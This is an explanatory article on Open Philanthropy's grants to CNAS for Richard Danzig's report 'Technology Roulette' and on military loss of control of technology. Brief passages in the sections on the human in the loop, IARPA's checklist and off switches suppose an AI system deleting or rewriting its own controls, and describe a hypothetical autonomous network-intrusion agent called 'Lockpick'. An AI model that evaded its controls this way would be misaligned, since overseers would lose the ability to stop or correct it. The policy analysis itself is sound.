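# Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center for a New American Security for Richard Danzig's work on technological risk

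## The two grants: who paid, how much, and for what

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended two grants to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defense and foreign policy. The grants, $260,000 in August 2017 and $400,352 in September 2018, totaled $660,352. Both paid for work by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, on the risks of advanced technology. On May 30, 2018, CNAS published Danzig's report *Technology Roulette*, in which he argues that the American military will sometimes lose control of the technologies it creates.

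### The funder, the think tank and the author

"Recommended" is Open Philanthropy's usual word for its part in a grant. A member of its staff investigates a proposal, and the organization then recommends that a donor pay for it. Here the donor was apparently Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which lists both grants among its own. Good Ventures' *CNAS* (2017) says Open Philanthropy "awarded" the money, while Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security* (2018) uses "recommended", but the difference is probably unimportant.

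Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007. Both left two years later to join the Obama administration, Campbell at the State Department and Flournoy at the Pentagon, and in March 2013 they became co-chairs of CNAS's board (CNAS 2013). Campbell left again in January 2021 for a White House post, and Estep (2021) placed him in a line of CNAS leaders who had gone on to make policy. This movement between CNAS and government is a large part of the think tank's appeal to a funder who wants an idea to reach officials. CNAS's donors have also included weapons makers such as Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin, so it was a slightly surprising place to argue that better military technology does not by itself bring security.

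The grants were small beside the think tank's income. ProPublica's *Center For New American Security Inc*, a compilation of its tax filings, puts revenue at $12.5 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2017 and $7.8 million for the next. The 2017 grant equals about 2% of the first figure and the 2018 grant about 5% of the second. (The second year was a lean one, in which CNAS spent $2.8 million more than it took in.)

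Danzig, born in 1944, trained as a lawyer and earned a doctorate at Oxford. He worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 1977 to 1981, then served as Under Secretary of the Navy from 1993 to 1997 and as Secretary of the Navy from November 1998 to January 2001. In 2007 and 2008 he advised Barack Obama's presidential campaign on national security. When Open Philanthropy described the manuscript it was about to fund, it gave biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI as examples of the risks in question. Danzig had worked on the first two. SourceWatch's *Richard J. Danzig* lists him as a member of a Department of Homeland Security panel on bioterrorism, and in 2014 he lectured on his paper *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, about the security risks of America's dependence on computer systems.

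When CNAS received the two grants for Danzig's work, he was an ordinary member of its board, though some biographies still call him its chairman. He was chairman from 2009 until March 2013, when, according to CNAS, he handed over to Campbell and Flournoy and stayed on the board. Campbell was chairman in January 2018, between the two grants (CNAS 2018), and Estep still counted Danzig as a board member three years later.

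That arrangement is not improper in itself. In a later tax filing, CNAS reported a policy that board members with a conflict of interest stay out of the discussion and the vote. Readers of the grant pages would still want to know about the arrangement, but Open Philanthropy introduced Danzig on both pages only as a former Secretary of the Navy. The 2017 page does cite his CNAS biography, its only listed source.

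### The 2017 grant

Helen Toner, then on Open Philanthropy's staff, investigated the first grant. Danzig had already drafted a manuscript on the risks that advanced technology posed to the US government, with guidance on handling them. The $260,000 was for him to revise and publish it, host a workshop, and give about four speeches on technological risk to military and intelligence officials.

Danzig had chosen his subject and drafted at least one version of his argument before the award, so Open Philanthropy endorsed an existing thesis rather than commissioning one. Some of the work might have happened without the grant, since a former Navy Secretary on the board of a think tank that publishes reports could easily have found a publisher. But few authors work unpaid, and the grant may well have added time for revision, as well as the workshop and the speeches.

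### The 2018 grant

Claire Zabel investigated the second grant, which was 54% larger than the first. Open Philanthropy describes it in *Center for a New American Security* (2018) as a "renewal and expansion" of the first. Danzig had no manuscript to finish this time. He planned to keep sharing the ideas of *Technology Roulette* with US officials and to start sharing them with national security leaders abroad, who are the only new element in the description. The 2018 plan doesn't give a number of events or list any countries, whereas the 2017 plan included a workshop and a rough number of speeches.

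Open Philanthropy labeled both grants as "outreach". The 2017 grant financed *Technology Roulette*. The 2018 grant came at least three months after the report was published, too late to have paid for the writing, the launch event that June, or any promotion Danzig did over the summer.

### Why Open Philanthropy paid

Open Philanthropy gave two reasons in 2017. The main one was its "broad alignment" with many of Danzig's concerns and suggestions. For example, both believed that the national security community (the military, the intelligence agencies, and the civilian officials and advisory bodies that oversee or advise them) should spend more time on accidents and emergent risks, and on how to respond to them. Emergent risks here are those that arise from the interaction of systems and that no one designed into any of them.

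Agreement with a grantee is a good reason to fund him only if their shared view is right, and Open Philanthropy published no evidence that officials were neglecting these dangers. Neglect is plausible, since armed forces exist to deal with enemies and one would expect accidents to come second. But a skeptic could reply that the American military has dealt with accidents for as long as it has had aircraft and nuclear weapons, and could ask what it was missing. The case for the grants also depends on the assumption that officials who think more about a dangerous technology will handle it more carefully. Some might, but others might conclude from the danger that their own side had better get the technology first.

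The second reason was that Open Philanthropy saw Danzig as a particularly good person to carry this message into the national security community, because he had worked there. The evidence for this is much stronger, and few people outside government had better access to the audience the grant was meant to reach. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Richard Danzig* lists membership of the Defense Policy Board and the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, and consulting for the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. MIT Seminar XXI's *Richard Danzig Session Overview* gives consulting for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies as his main activity in recent years.

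But Danzig's access is also a reason to doubt that the grant was needed, since a paid Pentagon adviser can already meet officials. The grant makes most sense if it gave him time to talk about technological risk instead of the subjects his clients had hired him for, or if it helped him reach officials he would not otherwise have met. Open Philanthropy may have thought it would, but it did not write that down. It also had to assume that officials who respect a speaker will change what their agencies do, and not just listen to him.

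Open Philanthropy published almost no reasoning for the larger grant. It recorded what the first grant had produced and what Danzig planned to do next. It did not report how officials had received *Technology Roulette* or whether the workshop and the four speeches had taken place, and it did not explain why it increased the amount by half. Presumably its reasons from 2017 still applied, and the renewal suggests that it was satisfied. Someone other than the investigator wrote both grant pages, and CNAS staff reviewed them before publication, so any doubts Open Philanthropy had are unlikely to appear there.

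Open Philanthropy filed both grants under global catastrophic risks, its broad category for very large-scale dangers, rather than under its narrower program on risks from advanced AI. The broader category fits the manuscript, in which AI was one example among several. Totals of Open Philanthropy's AI grants by program will therefore omit these two.

### Later grants to the same think tank

Open Philanthropy classed most of its later funding for CNAS as AI grants. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security* (2020) covers projects on AI and security by Paul Scharre, who ran the think tank's technology program when *Technology Roulette* came out. Another grant supported a working group of experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe on confidence-building measures for military AI, which are steps states take to avoid miscalculation and conflict. Good Ventures' *Center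 for a New American Security* (2022) describes a larger, three-year grant for work on AI policy and governance. Open Philanthropy first listed that grant at $4,816,710, and a revision in April 2024 changed the amount to the figure below. Good Ventures also lists an even larger grant after that one.

| Purpose of the grant to CNAS | Amount | Filed under |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy and governance, follow-on grant, three years | $8,324,325 | AI risk |
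| AI policy and governance, July 2022, three years | $5,149,398 | AI risk |
| Danzig's outreach, September 2018 | $400,352 | Global catastrophic risks |
| Danzig's manuscript and outreach, August 2017 | $260,000 | Global catastrophic risks |
| Report on the strategic lessons of COVID-19 | $250,000 | Global catastrophic risks |
| Scharre's AI and security projects, October 2020 | $116,744 | AI risk |
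| Working group on militarized AI, 18 months | $101,187 | AI risk |
| Planning grant for AI governance projects | $24,350 | AI risk |

Danzig's grants were generous for one person's work. Together they come to about three times what Scharre's projects and the working group received combined. They were small compared with the governance grants, since the July 2022 award alone gave CNAS an average of $1.7 million a year, more than Danzig's work received in total. Open Philanthropy does not mention Danzig in its descriptions of the later AI grants, though his grants were perhaps the start of a relationship that grew.

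### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy published no budget for either Danzig grant, so there is no public breakdown between Danzig's own time, CNAS staff, travel and overhead. It did not say how long the money was to last, though the governance grants have a stated term. It also did not say publicly what would count as success.

Danzig's pay is partly public because American nonprofits must report what they pay their directors. CNAS's filings, compiled by ProPublica, list him as an unpaid director in fiscal 2017 and 2018, then with pay of $240,000 in fiscal 2019 and $190,000 in fiscal 2020. By fiscal 2022 he was unpaid again. The IRS's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the form on which CNAS reports these figures, covers pay for the calendar year that ends within the fiscal year, so the two sums are for 2018 and 2019.

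In its filing for the year to September 2020, CNAS listed Danzig as an independent contractor paid $190,000 for "consulting", not for sitting on its board. It reported that he worked two hours a week as a director, the same as the other outside directors, who were unpaid.

The timing of Danzig's pay fits the grants well, beginning in the year *Technology Roulette* came out and continuing through the year after the second award. If the grants covered all $430,000 of his pay, it would account for about 65% of the $660,352, but the filings cannot confirm that they covered any of it. CNAS did not link the payments to any particular grant, it could have hired Danzig for other work in the same years, and the public copy of its 2020 filing replaces the contributors' names with the word "restricted".

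## Why the report expects militaries to lose control of new technology

In *Technology Roulette*, Danzig accepts the national security community's main aim of having better technology than any potential opponent. He disagrees only with the idea that this technological superiority amounts to security.

Danzig expects militaries to lose control of new technology, but he uses "loss of control" broadly to cover accidents, emergent effects and sabotage. A bomb that explodes with twice the expected force counts, as does a missile battery that shoots at a friendly plane. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI*, which draws on an interview with Danzig, treats a hostile military AI as one extreme case and simple error as far more likely. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to build superintelligent AI, borrows the title of Danzig's *Technology Roulette* and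 calls that project an extreme case of "technology roulette". It uses "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean that people can no longer constrain a superintelligent system. A reader could consider that outcome unlikely and still accept Danzig's argument.

### The argument

In the executive summary that CNAS published, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Complex, opaque, novel and interacting technologies produce accidents, emergent effects and sabotage. (Induction from nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems, which Danzig extends to AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems.)
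2. Superiority strengthens deterrence, but deterrence discourages attacks and not accidents. (A point of logic.)
3. Other countries soon acquire what one country invents. (Induction.)
4. Those countries will probably have less ambitious and less well-funded safety standards than the United States. (Inference.)
5. So the pursuit of superiority raises the risk of losing control. (Inference from the rest.)
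6. Nobody can reliably estimate the risk, and there is no apparent way to keep it from growing. (A judgment.)

History supports the claim that some accidents will happen. The standard explanation comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) applied it to weapons two years before Danzig's report. In a complex system, the parts interact in ways that nobody can work out in advance. If the system is also "tightly coupled", one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called the results "normal accidents", meaning that they are rare but inevitable over a long enough time. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) gives an example from 2007, when a software fault caused eight F-22 fighters to lose navigation and some communications as they crossed the international date line.

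The number of accidents depends as much on how often a weapon encounters friendly forces as on its failure rate. Even a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking its own side in any encounter would, on average, do so 200 times in a campaign with two million such encounters.

The same history also shows people getting better at preventing accidents. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. It then started a strict safety program called SUBSAFE and, according to Scharre, has never lost a submarine that the program certified. Nuclear power and space travel became safer too. Scharre doubts that many militaries could copy SUBSAFE for autonomous weapons, and he may be right. But past experience is much better evidence that accidents will continue than that they will increase. Danzig expects an increase because interactions between systems are growing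 in number and complexity.

The point about deterrence is hard to dispute for accidents, but it fits sabotage badly, because a saboteur intends harm and may well be put off by fear of retaliation. Deterrence can also make an accident more dangerous. In *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Danzig imagined a cyberattack by another country's AI system. The victim might not know whether it was a real attack, a malfunction or something like a laboratory leak. A country that had promised to retaliate would have to decide whether to do so without knowing which it was.

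Danzig probably overstates his case when he writes that the spread of technology "almost invariably closely follows" innovation. Breaking Defense cites the atomic bomb, satellites and stealth aircraft as examples, but the bomb fits poorly. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas many experts in the 1960s expected dozens, and the article itself credits arms control for this. Software should be easier to copy than a bomb, so the claim may hold better for AI. Scharre offers one piece of evidence that other countries have weaker safety standards: Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents than American ones.

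The inference about superiority is incomplete, because Danzig's premises show that innovation raises the risk but not quite that American innovation does. If the United States stopped trying to lead, another country might invent the same things a little later, and American forces would still have to operate around them. Other writers blame haste, which would complete the inference, since a country can choose to hurry less whatever its rivals invent. An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that the perception of an AI race would push every country to deploy unsafe systems. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the harsher charge that AI technologists use talk of an arms race to discard safety thresholds that date from the nuclear age. Danzig, however, did not conclude that the United States should slow down. In the 2025 interview he wanted the Pentagon to adopt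 AI faster, partly so that it could repair its own software before others attacked it.

The remaining claim is that nobody can estimate the risk. Scharre's best evidence is the physicist Richard Feynman's inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, and its managers at about 1 in 100,000. The risk from military systems should be even harder to estimate, because a test cannot reproduce what an enemy will do. But if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show that it outweighs the benefit of better weapons. Danzig's argument is therefore strong only against officials who leave the risk out of their calculations.

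### Three cases

Breaking Defense illustrated the argument with several historical cases, taken from Danzig's work "and other sources". It explicitly credited only the last of the three below to him.

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The test, Castle Bravo, was the largest explosion the country has ever set off, and its fallout contaminated more than 600 people. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) calls it "oft reported" that the yield was twice what the designers expected. The usual explanation is that they misjudged how one form of lithium in the fuel would behave. Scientists and officers had assured politicians and the Marshall Islanders that they understood what would happen, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein in Warrior Maven's *Those Who Witnessed Castle Bravo Looked Into Armageddon*.

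The Bravo nuclear test shows that experts with every reason to be careful can be confident and wrong about something new. But their mistake was about a physical quantity, and a single explosion revealed it. An AI system can pass many tests and still fail in a situation they didn't cover. Danzig also sees AI as harder to contain than nuclear weapons, which cannot copy themselves or rewrite their own controls.

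The Patriot, an American air defense system, is a closer match. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly planes, killing everyone aboard. Scharre reconstructs both incidents. On March 24 (March 23 in some accounts), a Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft also failed, as it had in many exercises. The operator gave the approval the battery needed to fire.

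The Army then kept its Patriots on standby. On April 2 one of them falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" without realizing or remembering that it was in automatic mode, and it fired. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 nearby, for reasons that Army investigators had not established when Scharre wrote.

According to Breaking Defense, the Patriot operator in the Tornado shootdown failed to override the machine in time. In Scharre's more detailed account, the operator reviewed the machine's proposal, as a human in the loop is supposed to do, and mistakenly approved it. The two friendly-fire shootdowns made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war. Measured against the 41,000 sorties that friendly aircraft flew, the failure rate was tiny, which is Scharre's point about exposure.

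Engineers wrote the rules that the Patriot's software followed, and the Army was later able to correct the faults. Faults in a machine-learning system may be harder to find because the system derives its rules from examples, so the comparison probably understates the danger of AI in this respect.

Danzig's example is the start of the First World War. The great powers had railroads, telegraphs and mobilization plans that nobody had used together on such a scale, and whichever side deployed first would gain an advantage. The Kaiser had the authority to decide, but when he asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France, his generals said no, because changing the plan would throw the army into chaos, and they gave him no other option.

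This is the loosest of the analogies. German officers had written the plan, so one could as easily call it bad planning as loss of control. Political scientists also dispute whether wars begin by accident at all. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) points to that debate and cites an article by Dan Reiter subtitled "Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen". AI might even have helped the Kaiser, since Breaking Defense suggests that it could rewrite a complex plan on the fly, though perhaps nobody would have understood the new plan.

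### Whether accidents have to be expected

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks normal accident theory places the causes of accidents too late. He argues that someone makes the important mistakes before a crew faces a confusing screen, often a decade or more earlier and in a contractor's office.

He blames the waterfall model, in which the military writes its requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and the people who will use it first try it near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who tested an early Patriot interface, told Ding that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings", but the Army still fielded it.

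Several of the accidents Ding discusses involved faults that somebody knew about. In 1991 a timing error in the Patriot's software let an Iraqi missile hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. Specialists had already written a fix but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard, after its crew reported that the plane was descending when it was climbing. An engineer on the ship's combat system had argued for a display that showed whether an aircraft was gaining or losing height, but he lost, so the crew had to work it out by comparing readings during combat.

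Ding also describes a success, the software that the US Air Force used to schedule flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. An Air Force unit, Kessel Run, had developed the software in close contact with users. When the program had trouble handling the number of flights, the team made several fixes within 12 hours.

If Ding is right, Danzig was too pessimistic in seeing no apparent way to keep the risks from increasing, because buying software differently would reduce at least the accidents that begin with poor design. Ding's argument does less to weaken the forecast that accidents will happen. He accepts that the F/A-18 shootdown fits normal accident theory fairly well, because Patriot radars operating close together produced false tracks that developers would have struggled to foresee. He also expects large contractors to resist reform. And his evidence that better development prevents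 accidents is thin, since it comes from one 17-day operation in which a failure would have stranded planes rather than fired missiles.

### The human in the loop

Pentagon officials have tended to answer such worries by promising to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a machine's action beforehand. Danzig writes that this offers "little and declining benefit".

The reasons in the Breaking Defense article mostly concern what happens before a person decides. Few commanders now see a battle directly. Computers combine data from radars, satellites and drones and display the result on a screen. A commander who relies entirely on a computer's information is poorly placed to check it. The person deciding may also have only seconds, and may be a newly trained 18-year-old or an officer who will change jobs before learning the system well. If an AI system wrongly attributed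 a North Korean attack on the American power grid to Russia, a person would still choose whether to retaliate, but against the wrong country.

At the same think tank, Scharre had argued for keeping people in the loop. He compares three arrangements. With a human "in the loop", the machine waits for approval before it continues. With a human "on the loop", it continues unless someone intervenes. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene in time. He worries about how much damage a faulty system can do before someone corrects it, which depends on how dangerous its task is and how long the correction takes. A person who must approve each shot works like a circuit breaker, preventing one error from leading straight to another. Operators failed to prevent either Patriot shootdown, but they stopped the batteries afterward. A fully autonomous Patriot with the same faults could have kept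 attacking friendly planes until it ran out of missiles.

People also notice things that no one programmed a machine to look for. Over Serbia in 1999, an American crew was steering a missile toward a suspected radar when, seconds from impact, they saw what looked like a church steeple. They ditched the missile in a field. In 1983, a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would not consist of five missiles and reported a malfunction. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov's decision is the best counterexample to Danzig's view, although nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

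Danzig and Scharre disagree less than they seem to. Danzig doubts that a person will catch a machine's error, while Scharre mainly wants someone there to stop a second one. Army investigators found that the Patriot community trusted its system "without question", and Scharre warns that such operators are in the loop in name only. In a footnote on chess, he says a human partner adds nothing to a computer when a player has only 30 to 60 seconds, and he expects that time limit to grow as computers improve. This is very close to Danzig's "declining benefit". Competition also encourages militaries to rely less on human control because, as CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) points out, faster reactions are an advantage in battle and machines already react faster than people.

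However, "little" seems too strong as a general verdict. Petrov and the crew over Serbia succeeded because they had time to think and had information that the machine lacked. People probably help a lot when both conditions hold, but not much when a crew has about a minute and a single source of information, as with the Tornado.

In the 2025 interview, Danzig applied his argument to a president who learns of an incoming nuclear attack and has perhaps 30 minutes to decide how to respond. Satellites detect the launch and feed data to models. The president is unlikely to understand either the detection methods or the models, so machines may have largely shaped his decision before he makes it. "We exaggerate the role of humans now," Danzig said. He allowed that it might still matter whether the president found an attack plausible at that moment, which is the kind of judgment Petrov made.

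Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative based on interviews with 32 experts, not including Danzig. They suggest that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient". Several interviewees feared "good decisions based on bad information", and one worried that a polished briefing written by a language model would lead a president to assume his staff had thought it through. These are individual opinions, not a consensus. Danzig worries most about error, whereas the interviewees often had in mind an enemy who deceives the president.

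In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise therefore covers the information the president receives as well as the order itself. But an officer who passes on a computer's warning may be no better able to check it than the president is. Shaw and colleagues also heard that new technology could make warnings of attack more reliable. The president would then depend on machines as much as before but be less likely to be misled by them.

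## What the report tells governments to do

Danzig sees no way to stop the risk of losing control from growing, but he thinks the armed forces can slow its growth and limit the damage. In the executive summary that CNAS published, he recommends that they give accidents some of the effort they now give to attacks, design new systems with failure in mind, and help their opponents keep control too.

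### Planning and design

Planning is probably the cheapest of these measures. An exercise might begin with an American drone crossing a border by mistake. Officers would practice stopping it, finding out what happened and telling the other government. They wouldn't need to know how likely the accident was, which Danzig thinks nobody can know. A base that can work without its computer network is better off whether an enemy or a bug took the network down. But officers can't rehearse the unforeseen accidents that Danzig also expects.

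Danzig wants the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to ask how a system will fail and recover, as well as how well and how efficiently it works. He wants this done at the design stage, before anyone depends on the system. He cites the insecurity of digital information systems, where he considers it "exceedingly costly, perhaps impossible" to regain control afterward. *AI Accidents*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, gives a supporting example in COBOL, a programming language from 1960 that airlines and federal agencies still use. Flawed machine-learning models could last as long.

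Danzig takes the protections around nuclear weapons as his model. According to Breaking Defense, the United States once accidentally dropped two nuclear bombs on North Carolina, and neither detonated. Fail-safe design is meant to prevent detonation in such accidents, though luck may also have helped.

Safeguards take time, and a military that believes it is in a race may not want to wait for them. Renee Wegrzyn, then a program manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's main research agency, answered this objection for gene editing by saying that a car has brakes so that its driver can go fast. The analogy works for a driver who expects to crash without brakes, but a commander in the middle of a war might reasonably prefer an unreliable drone this year to a reliable one in three years. Danzig's advice is much stronger for systems that will stay in service for decades, since a delay of a few months is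 then small and a flaw lasts a long time.

### The questions that IARPA asked

*Technology Roulette* reproduces a working checklist from IARPA, the intelligence research agency for which Danzig consulted. Jason Matheny, who directed it from 2015 to 2018, explained the reasoning in Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023). Agencies of this type usually vet a proposal with a standard set of questions about its aim, novelty, cost and risks, but not about how a competitor would respond. Matheny also thought that officials trusted their guards and sealed rooms too much. He put the chance that someone steals a given classified technology at 10% or more. IARPA therefore added six groups of questions, which in substance were these:

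1. How soon could a major rival turn the technology into a weapon after learning of it? How soon could a terrorist group as well funded as al-Qaeda was in the 2000s?
2. If someone leaked, stole or copied the technology, would the United States regret having developed it? Would any advantage of being first last once a competitor followed?
3. How might foreign intelligence services misread the program, and what would make that less likely?
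4. Can defenses come before the offensive capability, or alongside it?
5. Can designers make the technology harder to steal, copy and mass-produce?
6. Which red-team exercises, in which skeptics play the opponent, would help answer these questions? Whose verdict would the program manager respect?

A hypothetical program called Lockpick would build an AI agent that breaks into an opponent's military networks, chooses its own route through them and copies useful documents, all without contact with an operator.

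A rival could probably turn Lockpick into a weapon quickly, since an agent that can copy a file can also delete one. The United States might well regret a leak, because so much of its economy and military runs on networks. A foreign service that found the agent could easily mistake spying for preparation for an attack.

Honest answers would change Lockpick, though they might not end it. IARPA could begin by using the agent to find and repair flaws in American networks. It could keep the AI model on guarded servers and send out only small, disposable tools, although the agent would then need a connection to those servers and lose some of its independence. It could also put nuclear command networks off limits and pay outsiders to play a rival who had captured a copy of the agent.

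The question about regret rules out fewer programs than it seems to. If the chance of theft is 10%, the expected harm from theft outweighs a program's benefit only when a theft would do more than ten times as much harm as the program does good. Few programs would fail that test, and those that did would involve the kinds of technology Matheny fears most, such as engineered pathogens.

The checklist contains no direct question about accidents, which is odd in a report about them. The first five groups of questions concern what other people might do with the technology or think of it, and the sixth concerns who should check the answers. Lockpick's manager would never have to say what happens if the agent moves from a military network into a hospital's and shuts it down. Matheny's own practice may have been broader, since in The Cipher Brief's *Getting the intelligence edge with high risk high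 payoff research* he included the possibility that misapplying a technology would itself be catastrophic.

An essay in Lawfare describes another kind of risk that involves neither misuse nor malfunction, such as the effect of AI on nuclear deterrence. Even if Lockpick worked perfectly and a rival understood exactly what it was for, the rival might put its nuclear forces on higher alert for fear that the agent could reach their controls.

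The checklist also relies on answers from people with a stake in them. Matheny said program managers are judged mainly on whether their programs win approval. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* lists misrepresentation by managers seeking resources as one reason the American military expects too much of new technology. Red teams should correct for this, but Matheny said research agencies seldom use them this way. Independent research centers test whether a technology works, but the agencies rarely ask them to play an enemy who has stolen it. He said one reason is that people find it awkward to break something they are paying to build.

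### Off switches

One technical answer to IARPA's question about barriers to copying is to build in limits, and Breaking Defense gives two examples. Stuxnet, malware tailored to Iran's nuclear program, would shut itself down after a set time. DARPA's Safe Genes program sought similar limits for altered DNA, such as added genes that suppress the others when a certain enzyme triggers them. Such limits are appealing in biology because genetic changes could affect whole populations over many generations, as the Long Now Foundation (2017) noted when it introduced a talk by Wegrzyn.

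An expiry date limits how long a program runs, but people can still learn from the program. Security researchers found Stuxnet in 2010, well before its expiry date, on computers far from its target. Anyone with a copy could study its methods or remove the date. Similarly, someone who stole a copy of an AI model could delete a check in the software around it, and an AI system that could rewrite its own controls might itself delete the check.

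Genetic switches have a different weakness because they must keep working as the organism reproduces. A mutation can break the switch, and if the switch harms the organism, natural selection will favor the mutants. Someone also has to get the trigger to every organism that carries the altered gene, which is feasible in a laboratory but probably not in a wild mosquito population. Off switches therefore protect better against an owner's carelessness than against deliberate theft.

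### The Pentagon and Congress

The Pentagon had a policy on the failure of autonomous weapons before Danzig wrote his report. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), contains guidelines to "minimize the probability and consequences" of failures. That aim sounds much like Danzig's, but it was already in the 2012 version.

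The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that still lacks a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon has revealed little about how it applies the directive, which makes it hard to tell how much the policy restrains anyone.

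A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank. The memorandum aimed to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. A week later Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks to American troops and allies, and asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce them if the new version shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment.

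Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul* described the update as still pending that summer. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a public announcement of a new text. Because AI changes fast, an annual review could improve safety by giving the Pentagon regular chances to add safeguards. But officials with orders to remove barriers seem more likely to use it to drop safeguards.

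The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill, finished on June 10, comes much closer to Danzig's recommendations. It would require autonomous systems to let a person supervise and stop them, and to have fail-safe mechanisms for returning to manual control. It would also create a repository for records of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses matter because they are more common than disasters and can reveal the same faults. The repository would record American incidents for American officials, but Danzig also wanted reporting systems that opponents agree on.

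The committee would also ban the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. A president could therefore make the final decision from a list of targets that AI had drawn up, which is the kind of influence that worries Danzig.

The Arms Control Association traces most of the committee's text to a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced two days earlier. None of this shows that *Technology Roulette* influenced the text. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the Pentagon's budget request would have cut funding by two-thirds for the office that would have to test these systems. The text was a committee draft, which Congress can change or drop before it becomes law.

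In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters. A November 30 memo calls for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's one-sentence mission statement covers speed, scale and cost but not accidents. This is weak evidence about how the command will behave, but it suggests what its leaders will have to deliver first.

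### Working with opponents

Danzig calls cooperation with opponents the most demanding part of his advice. He argues that it is in America's own interest, because a pathogen, computer virus or AI system that another country releases by accident could harm Americans as much as one released by the United States. He proposes agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties. Under a reporting system, for example, a government would tell its neighbor about a stray missile before the neighbor took it for an attack. A common contingency plan could specify who calls whom and what each side does while it waits for an explanation.

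Rivals may not reciprocate. This is a serious problem for a treaty that limits weapons, because the side that complies could end up weaker. It matters less for accident reports, since a country that has just fired a missile by mistake has its own reasons to say so. The harder problem with these reports is getting the other side to believe them, because an attacker could also call its attack an accident. A report will help only if the other side can check it or the reporting country has a record of honest reports.

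Software differs from warheads most in how hard it is to inspect. Inspectors can count missiles, but a military can copy software in seconds and change it after they leave. An inspection close enough to be useful might also teach a rival how to defeat the software. It isn't clear what inspectors would count, either. Scharre, in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), described AI as a general-purpose technology rather than a discrete one like a fighter jet. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

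Danzig replies that nuclear arms control was also laborious and imperfect, and still made the world safer. He points to hotlines, inspections, and the small number of nuclear powers compared with what experts once feared. But that number also stayed small because the material for a bomb is hard to make and many countries that could have built one relied on American protection instead. Danzig himself thinks nuclear weapons were easier to contain than AI. Matheny made a similar comparison with pathogens, which, unlike warheads, can multiply on their own.

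The nuclear precedent is fairly good for hotlines, accident notices and joint planning, which need no inspection of anyone's code, but poor for limits on how much military AI a country may have. Danzig's most modest and most convincing proposal, which he made to Breaking Defense, is that the United States should "start to plan with our potential competitors" so that each side understands the risks of a mistake.

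### The United States and China

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words, quoted in *Biden and Xi agree on human control of nuclear weapons* (Çıtak, 2024). China had never taken this position publicly before. It had resisted nuclear talks for months, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

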